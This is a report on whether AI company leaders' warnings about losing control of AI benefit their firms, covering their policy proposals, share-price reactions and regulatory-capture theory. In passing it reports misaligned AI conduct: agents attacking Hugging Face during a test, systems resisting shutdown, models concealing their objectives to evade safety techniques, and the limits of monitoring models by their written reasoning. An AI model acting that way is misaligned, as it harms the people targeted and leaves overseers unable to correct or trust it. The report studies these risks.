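# Warnings of AI loss of control from Silicon Valley, and whether they serve the industry

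## What the warnings say, who issues them and what they ask for

Since 2023, the heads of the leading American artificial intelligence companies have publicly warned that people may lose control of the systems these companies build. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their warnings cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the successors they expect to build in the next few years. During 2026 they began making requests along with their warnings, and by the end of November Amodei was asking for laws that would let a government forbid a company to train a model. Critics in the United States, Europe and China suspect that the warnings benefit the companies commercially.

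### What loss of control means

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Both conditions must hold. When a chatbot invents a court case, it acts against its user's intentions, but this is an ordinary malfunction because the user can ignore it and the developer can fix it. A criminal who gets a model's help in designing a pathogen is misusing a system that does what he asks. An employer who replaces clerks with software may cause hardship, but the software may be working as ordered.

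The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes three routes to catastrophe that researchers and industry leaders imagine: people deliberately use AI to do harm, a system does harm by following an instruction too literally, or a system acquires an objective that conflicts with what people want. A badly worded instruction leads to loss of control only if nobody can intervene once the problem appears. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of the field, explains in the article that intervention might fail because a system that must keep running to reach its goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Specialists call the underlying fault misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

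Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also worry about a case that fits the definition awkwardly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, their memo of 30 November 2026, they write that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The system might do what people intend at first, but they could no longer check it, and so could not correct it if it later went wrong. Earlier in November, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman spoke of a gradual handover under competitive pressure, which might be accidental or intentional. "I don't want to be a Labrador," he said. This worry is as much about people depending on AI as about AI rebelling, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

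### From the pause letter to November 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but they did not stop. That May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, and that an international inspectorate like the nuclear one would eventually have to supervise the largest projects. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, though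 none of them had signed the pause letter. Unlike the letter, the statement contained no specific request to their companies.

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. The essay runs to some 20,000 words and covers AI-assisted bioweapons, systems that escape human control, mass job loss and concentrated power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that Amodei had voiced all of these concerns for years, and that the new elements were starker language, shorter timelines and the remedies. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood excerpts on his website, Amodei also responded to critics who had said that experiments showing misalignment "entrap" a model by putting it in situations that logically invite bad behaviour. He answered that ordinary training may contain such traps too, and that developers may recognise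 them only in hindsight.

By June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His new essay listed four dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had until then mostly sought transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data, which Amodei now judged "not enough".

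Then, over the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned for a way to slow down. On 12 September, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic with a warning, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that his rivals agreed. Altman promised to match Anthropic's main commitment, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Later that month Altman told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

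Three statements appeared within hours of each other on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei published a sequel with a plan for legislation, Altman and Brockman published their memo, and Hassabis endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what Burnham wants other governments to agree on, including that AI should follow human wishes and that people should be able to notice a failure and intervene. Hassabis added that human oversight and adjustable safety standards were essential, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI*, 2026). The report mentions no new commitment by Google. In July, Hassabis had made a more concrete proposal for a standards body to which companies would submit their most powerful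 models before release.

The same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported this in *AI leaders beg* on 2 December. They also reported that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, had rejected Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, and that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since the September essay.

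### Amodei's argument

Amodei had opposed slowing down in 2023, and his September essay is an account of why he changed his mind. Two developments did it.

One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Amodei writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason, and that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results, according to the summary in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. Both men are reporting from inside their companies, so outsiders can check only part of what they describe.

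The other development is the Hugging Face attack. Amodei concedes that it hurt no one and cost little, but he asks readers to imagine agents that are just as misaligned and more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, so the attack can't be dismissed as a failure specific to OpenAI. His forecast assumes that misalignment stays the same while capability grows. It fails if developers fix the misalignment faster than they add capability, which is what Amodei wants to give them time to do.

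He believes an extra year or two of work on current models, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger, because these models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Extra time would not have helped in 2023, he says, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He uses the term "pacing" for the policy of deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.

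The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic immediately committed itself to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. The evaluators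 matter more than the order of the steps, because a promise to go slowly means little if outsiders can't check whether the company keeps it.

In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei begins by arguing that the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies build and how well societies govern, and is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. (He has also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which is consistent with this view only if the figure is a forecast of how people will behave.) He thinks a leading company that builds carefully can get others to do the same, in what he calls a Race to the Top. In his example, Anthropic asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and those firms then take an interest in the practice. He admits that this approach has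 a drawback, because a company has more influence when it leads, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

A full stop remains, in his view, neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get there first, because the benefits are great and because he thinks careful companies can build AI safely. What has changed is that he no longer trusts voluntary restraint to do the job. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out the five principles he proposes for a law on frontier companies:

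1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally, as well as at release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security and for loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
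3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic granted voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier company.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

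The attention to internal use follows from the worry about self-improvement. A model can help to build its successor long before any customer sees it, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late. If each generation goes straight to work on the next, the interval between generations can also keep shrinking. The compulsory waiting period sets a minimum interval and gives human researchers time to study each new model. Amodei would allow ordinary AI assistance with programming and research, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where an AI builds its successor with no human involvement.

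He would also make the federal law a minimum that American states could exceed, and keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had followed the rules.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. It is also trying a 14-day waiting period, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He describes these measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

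The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but thinks they are too weak. He doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them, and says that evaluators have so far not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. His deeper complaint is that Amodei asserts, but never argues, that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, including China. The answer would separate Amodei's practical objection to stopping from his confidence in the technology, which the essay does not distinguish.

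### The limits Altman and Brockman propose

OpenAI's memo is much shorter and contains two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

To measure capability Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Over a text of *N* pieces it is

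$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", and OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time. As a common yardstick it has drawbacks. Two companies can compare results only if they test on the same text and divide it up consistently, and later training can make a model a far better hacker without making it a better predictor of text.

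The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably follow what a model is doing. They now do this largely by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Brockman said in November that this method may lose its value as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

The memo goes further than Amodei's principles in one respect. Amodei would hold a model back until safety catches up with it. Altman and Brockman would also tie the ceiling to what people can understand, so success in alignment alone might not lift it. They offer less than Amodei on enforcement. They call for shared standards among developers but name no law or agency, though OpenAI had separately asked on 9 September for mandatory rules. In the post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called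 the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot". Neither he nor Amodei gives a numerical threshold at which anyone would have to stop.

### Who is speaking, and what they have at stake

Company executives have the most to gain. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing and that xAI has raised $20 billion in one round. Kahn observes that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell to large businesses, which want reliable models. Even a plea for restraint can advertise a company's products. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day of Amodei's November essay, Mynavi News reports, after readers noticed his remark that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own. The executives also have something to lose, because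 a delayed model brings in no revenue. Altman and Brockman say that a pause in training and testing their most capable models in September came at "a real competitive cost", though they put no figure on it.

Current employees often own shares, so they have the same financial interest as executives, on a smaller scale, and they can lose their jobs for embarrassing their employer. Some give stronger warnings than their executives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI eliminates all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Stopping would reduce the value of their own shares.

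Employees who leave give up a salary, and sometimes shares they have not yet earned. They may gain an audience, as Coxon did, or a new career. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to work on independent evaluations, a field that would grow if governments adopted Amodei's plan. Former employees may still own stock in the company they criticise.

Scientists and officials outside the companies have no product to sell. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that increasingly capable systems could enable dangerous attacks. On the day of the three executives' statements, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors "remain highly uncertain"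 but believe that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and they see no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would suffice for much more capable systems. Scientists and officials also have interests in grants, budgets and influence, and the latest British budget included new money for testing frontier AI. But they do not gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic, so the grounds for suspecting Amodei do not apply to them without further argument.

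### Sincerity, benefit and truth

In this report, "the strategic-motive argument" means the claim that companies warn of loss of control because the warning benefits them. People who make it tend to conflate whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker profits from it, and whether it is true.

Suppose a roofer knocks on your door after a storm and says your roof will leak by winter. He profits if you hire him, but he may still believe what he says. He could be honest and wrong, or he could be a cheat who says the same thing at every door and happens to be right about yours. His gain, his sincerity and the condition of your roof each need different evidence. You can learn what he gains from his invoice and something about what he believes from what he has spent on his own roof, but someone has to inspect the attic to find out whether your roof will leak.

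Observers of the AI companies have sometimes separated whether a warning is sincere from whether it works as marketing. Kahn described the January essay as in many ways a very long marketing message, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. In 2023 The Algorithmic Bridge, in *Superintelligence*, called Altman both sincere and a kind of marketing genius. It judged him sincere because in February 2015, before he had a company to promote, he had written that people should fear and regulate superintelligence. That is decent evidence of what he believed, though a little weaker because he helped found OpenAI that December. The danger itself has to be judged on other evidence, since whether a swarm of agents could seize much of the internet within a year depends on what the agents can do and how well anyone can stop them, regardless of what Anthropic is worth.

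## How a warning can raise a company's value

A chief executive who warns that his product may escape human control also implies that it is powerful, or soon will be. Critics suspect that he mainly wants people to hear about its power. In their view, the warning convinces customers and investors that the company has something extraordinary, and their money then raises its revenue and valuation.

A warning can persuade people who would discount a boast, because a seller who dwells on the dangers of his own product sounds honest. He may also know something that buyers don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data months ahead, so a warning can be the first outside hint of what is coming. The effect should weaken as more people come to see warnings as advertising, as many critics already do.

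### From criti-hype to the pitch deck

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A critic who claims that a social network can steer its users' minds, for example, confirms what the network's salespeople tell advertisers. Vinsel was complaining mostly about academics, journalists and film-makers who took companies' boasts at face value and presented them as dangers. They were helping other people's companies, usually without meaning to. Critics of the AI industry have since applied the idea to executives, who make both the boasts and the warnings and own shares in their companies.

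The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, an article from the first half of 2026, calls Amodei's January essay a "pitch deck", the slides a start-up uses to ask investors for money. On this reading, each of the essay's main claims is also a selling point. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, it is a very attractive investment. If Anthropic is the responsible developer, it has an advantage over its rivals, and if China is catching up, funding Anthropic is patriotic. Only the first claim depends on the warning implying capability. The second is about trust, and it could win customers even if nobody thought Anthropic's models were stronger than its rivals' models.

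The New Republic adds that Amodei's remedies were too modest for someone who really expected civilisation to be at risk within a year or two. That criticism was fair to the January essay but is now out of date, since by November he wanted regulators to be able to stop a training run. The article does not go as far as calling executives hypocrites, because it describes them as unable to stop even if they wanted to, since staff would defect and investors would sue.

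Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes an academic version of this argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence is a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, and "deep hype" is a promise about it so grand and distant that nobody can check it yet. Deep hype can keep attracting money for years, whereas ordinary hype collapses when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of danger also gives companies and their backers authority. Investors who claim to be protecting humanity's future can present extreme risk-taking as a duty, and themselves rather than elected governments as the proper stewards of the technology.

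The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by industry leaders, but it does not measure whether those statements affected investment. Its argument also fits some recent warnings poorly. Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover, for example, has a date, and by September 2027 it will be clear whether he was too pessimistic.

### How a warning can lower it

A public warning is risky for a company because legislators, judges and voters hear it as well as investors. Officials and voters who believe the technology is as capable as the company says may want to restrict it.

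Coxon's resignation in September showed how quickly a warning can lead to calls for political action. His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios, and within about a day and a half members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and even Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually talks about beating China, said guardrails were needed. Axios describes the companies as in "full panic" about public dislike of AI, and says the worst case is that both parties rush to slow or stop it before an election. Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, yet his warning had much more effect than similar ones Amodei had been giving for years. A company that wanted to use fear as marketing therefore could not count on controlling how much fear it caused.

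Warnings can also expose a company to liability, because one that has publicly described a danger will struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. An AI company preparing to sell shares faces a real threat of restriction too. In June, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its own models. When Fortune (2026) asked about the planned offering, the cloud analyst David Linthicum answered, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." The control shows that Washington can limit what an AI company sells, but not that warnings provoke such limits.

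### When the warning pays

Suppose investors think a company has a 10 per cent chance of a payoff of 5,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing, so they value it at 500. After a warning, they believe the technology is stronger than they had thought and raise the chance to 12 per cent, which increases the value to 600. But the warning also creates a chance *r* that a government will impose a restriction that makes the company worthless. The company is then worth 600 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 500 only if *r* is below one in six.

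More generally, if the warning raises the chance of a payoff *X* from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it pays when

$$p_1(1-r)X > p_0X, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r < 1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

The payoff cancels out. However enormous the prize, what matters is the proportion by which the warning raises belief in it, and the result is quite sensitive to that and to how much damage a restriction does:

| Assumption | The warning pays if the added chance of restriction is below |
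|---|---|
| Belief rises from 10% to 12%, restriction destroys everything | 16.7% |
| Belief rises from 10% to only 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Investors are mostly convinced already, and belief rises from 80% to 82% | 2.4% |
| Belief rises from 10% to 12%, restriction destroys half the value | 33.3% |

The third row matters most for the present dispute. A frightening hint about its technology can help an unproven company a lot, but it does less for a company with large sales, because investors can look at those instead. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the valuation argument was probably stronger in 2023, when the industry had much less revenue.

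The example also assumes that a restriction is equally likely whether or not the technology works. Governments are surely more inclined to restrict a powerful technology than one that fails. If they restrict it only when it would otherwise have paid off, a 2 per cent overall chance of restriction (one sixth of 12 per cent) is enough to cancel the gain.

A delay alone costs a company much less. If investors discount the future at 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay reduces a payoff of 600 to about 545, which is still more than 500. A second year of delay would wipe out the gain. A company might therefore gain from asking for a short slowdown, and could do so more easily if the rules hurt its rivals more than itself.

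The risk of human extinction hardly affects what an AI company's shares are worth to an investor. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor who expects to die in that case, whatever he owns, has no financial reason to pay less for the shares, so he can believe the warning completely and still buy them.

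### What share prices did after the two essays

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, and AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10 per cent. The memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Micron lost about 6 per cent and 7 per cent respectively, and Nvidia lost more than 3 per cent. But IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reports gains for the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday, which slower AI progress might protect from competition.

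This pattern suggests that investors took the proposed slowdown seriously and worked out who would sell fewer chips and who would face less pressure. It is harder to say how much of the fall was due to the essay. Altman had also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank in particular, and Business Standard's *Asian AI stocks slide as top lab CEOs call for slower development* (2026) quotes an economist who also mentions uncertainty in the Middle East. Market watchers in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) had expected any weakness to be brief, since demand for chips exceeded supply. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so the September prices reflect the warning's effect on suppliers and one of OpenAI's backers, but do not directly show its effect on Anthropic.

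Anthropic was a public company by the time the November essay appeared, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, from $91.88 to $106.45. At first sight this is what the critics predict, because the company gained value after Amodei had asked for laws that could stop its products and had postponed training the next one.

But the rise has several other possible explanations. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) credits a continuing rebound in AI shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already gained about 11 per cent on the Friday before the essay, and that the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose 1.45 per cent on the Monday. MarketBeat's automated alert, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, lists two pieces of good news, a higher revenue estimate and Anthropic's addition to a stock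 index, which obliges some funds to buy the shares. It lists the training delay as bad news. The German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) names the essay as the trigger but concedes that nobody can show it caused the rally. It also records jumps of 8 to 12 per cent in the shares of the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which may reflect fear of AI attacks or just a good day for technology shares.

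The essay contained a capability claim as well as a warning. Adobe and Workday, which had risen in September, fell this time over the remark about replacing outside software. That remark would have been good for Anthropic's shares even without the warning.

Finance researchers usually test this with an event study. They use past prices, usually from several months, to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. They then subtract that normal movement from the share's movement on the day of the news, and check whether the remainder is larger than the share's usual fluctuations. A crude version for 30 November, which subtracts the Nasdaq's rise from Anthropic's, leaves about 14 percentage points. But Anthropic had been trading for only six days, in which its price had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10, and that was too short a time to establish its usual fluctuations. None of the market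 reports includes the calculation. A useful study would need many warnings from several listed companies, and would have to separate those that came with product news from those that didn't.

### The share offering

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced the draft filing for its planned listing, and on 26 October it published the full prospectus. In November it sold shares at $83 each, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market debut, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day 17 per cent higher, while American share indexes touched seven-month lows. That day Amodei again named loss of control among the risks of AI and promised to take as long as necessary over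 safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

So the warnings did not scare buyers away, but it is unclear whether they attracted any. Asianet Newsable quotes the economist Mohamed El-Erian, who thought investors were selling other shares to make room for Anthropic, and the fund manager Gene Munster, who said they still wanted "exposure" to AI. Neither mentions the dangers as an attraction. Before the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) had scored the company on factors including its dependence on suppliers and whether its founders would keep control.

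Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It tells investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights Anthropic's admission that its ability to measure models' alignment may decline, because models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

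Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose these risks, so it would be a mistake to read the warnings purely as salesmanship. American shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk from them, and Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Because lawyers include unlikely risks too, the list is only modest evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. But signing it was a bigger step than writing an essay. The State of AI, a website, argued in September that talk of extinction had carried unusually few drawbacks for Anthropic and had helped it stand out, but that the company would now have to put the risk in a document its officers and directors must sign.

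Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays the danger down. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as routine, and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If Anthropic's managers thought that frightening people sold shares, they passed up their best opportunity. The prospectus does promote the company's capabilities directly. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Amodei wants the law to slow this same process down. The prospectus is not evidence for the cynical view even if, as a cynic could reply, the essays had already frightened people and the lawyers then toned down the official version.

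### Timing and purpose

The New Republic's main evidence is that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after the January essay, timing the magazine calls "not coincidental". But investors in a round of that size were almost certainly in talks before the essay appeared, and they would have known Amodei's views already.

A gap of seventeen days is also unsurprising when a company warns and raises money as often as Anthropic does. Its 2026 calendar includes at least four big financing dates: the February round, the draft filing in June, the prospectus in October and the listing in November. More than a third of the days in the year fall within seventeen days of one of them. On 4 June, three days after the draft filing, the company's research institute published a paper urging the world to keep open the option of pausing AI development. In *The Trillion-Dollar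 Pause*, itbb dwells on that coincidence but rejects the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that Anthropic had already suffered a real loss for one of its safety positions.

An internal message proposing a warning to help a funding round, or an essay moved to suit one, would be better evidence of purpose. The public record contains a few small hints, and not all of them support the critics. Amodei asked the industry to slow down while his company was preparing to sell shares, which risked hurting the sale, and AI shares promptly fell. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, another automated alert, Anthropic's finance chief sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at an average of $90.60. They would have been worth about $13 million more at the close of the next trading day, after the essay came out. That is not what one would expect if the company's leaders had planned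 the essay to lift the share price, although executives often schedule such sales long in advance, so he may have had no choice about the date.

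## How a warning can lead to rules that favour large companies

A company that asks the government to restrict AI may still benefit if the restriction costs its competitors more. Critics who suspect this accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the industry, or its largest firms, rather than the public. They argue that the warnings frighten legislators into passing expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Economists developed most of the theory of regulatory capture between 1971 and 1983, with railways, oil refiners and bootleggers in mind.

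### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mainly benefits them. He argued that American oil companies had lobbied for limits on imports instead of cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, while a limit on entry leaves the gains with existing firms. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

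Industries also try to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. When lorries started taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared states' weight limits in the early 1930s and found them stricter where the average railway haul was short, which is where lorries compete best. But limits were looser in states with good roads or many farm lorries, so the railways were one influence among several.

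Stigler also argued that politics can reduce what the largest firms gain from regulation, because small companies have political influence out of proportion to their sales. When the government limited oil imports, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Exemptions for small AI companies are a similar concession.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now associate it with him. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

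### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler was mostly concerned with whole industries. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how one large firm can gain from a burden that falls on everybody, including itself. They imagine a dominant firm surrounded by many small ones. A new cost makes the small firms produce less, so the market price rises. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With its output unchanged, the condition is

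$$\Delta MC_F \times \frac{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_S}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon} > \Delta AC_D .$$

Here Δ*MC*<sub>F</sub> is the increase in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, and Δ*AC*<sub>D</sub> is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is *σ*, while *ε*<sub>S</sub> measures how strongly the small firms' supply responds to price and *ε* measures the same for customers' demand.

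Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, *ε*<sub>S</sub> is 2 and *ε* is 0.8. The fraction is then one half, so a rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $5. The dominant firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than $5. But if customers can easily do without the product, so that *ε* is 4, the price rises by only $1.67. The strategy therefore works badly for an AI company whose customers can turn to a free model that the rule doesn't cover.

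Salop and Scheffman list several advantages of raising rivals' costs over the older tactic of selling at a loss to drive them out of business. The large firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it profits even if its rivals survive. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut out rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

The classic theory fits AI imperfectly. It dealt with costs that grow with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, but an audit costs roughly the same whether a company sells a little or a lot. A fixed cost doesn't make the next sale more expensive, so it need not make a small firm charge more or sell less. It reduces competition when it leads a small firm to close, sell itself to a larger one or never start.

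### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how a self-interested group can benefit from other people's sincere campaigns. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers want the same laws because they can then sell illegal alcohol without competition from the bars. When Yandle worked in government, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might succeed in abolishing costly rules.

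In the AI debate, the obvious Baptists are academics and non-profits that worry about loss of control, and the obvious bootleggers are companies that would sell more if their competitors could not comply with new rules. An executive can be both, as Amodei would be if he believes what he writes in his essays while Anthropic gains from the law he wants.

Bootleggers' support for a ban on Sunday drinking is not evidence of whether Sunday drinking does harm, but it is a reason to read the details of the law, because sincere supporters may accept a clause that suits their less sincere allies. A bootlegger would be happy to close the bars but would not want more police on the back roads, so a useful test is whether a company supports enforcement against itself. Amodei's plan does well on this test, at least on paper. He wants outsiders placed inside Anthropic and limits on what the company does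 with its models before it sells them, and he would not let compliance with the law excuse the company from liability.

### How companies influence AI policy

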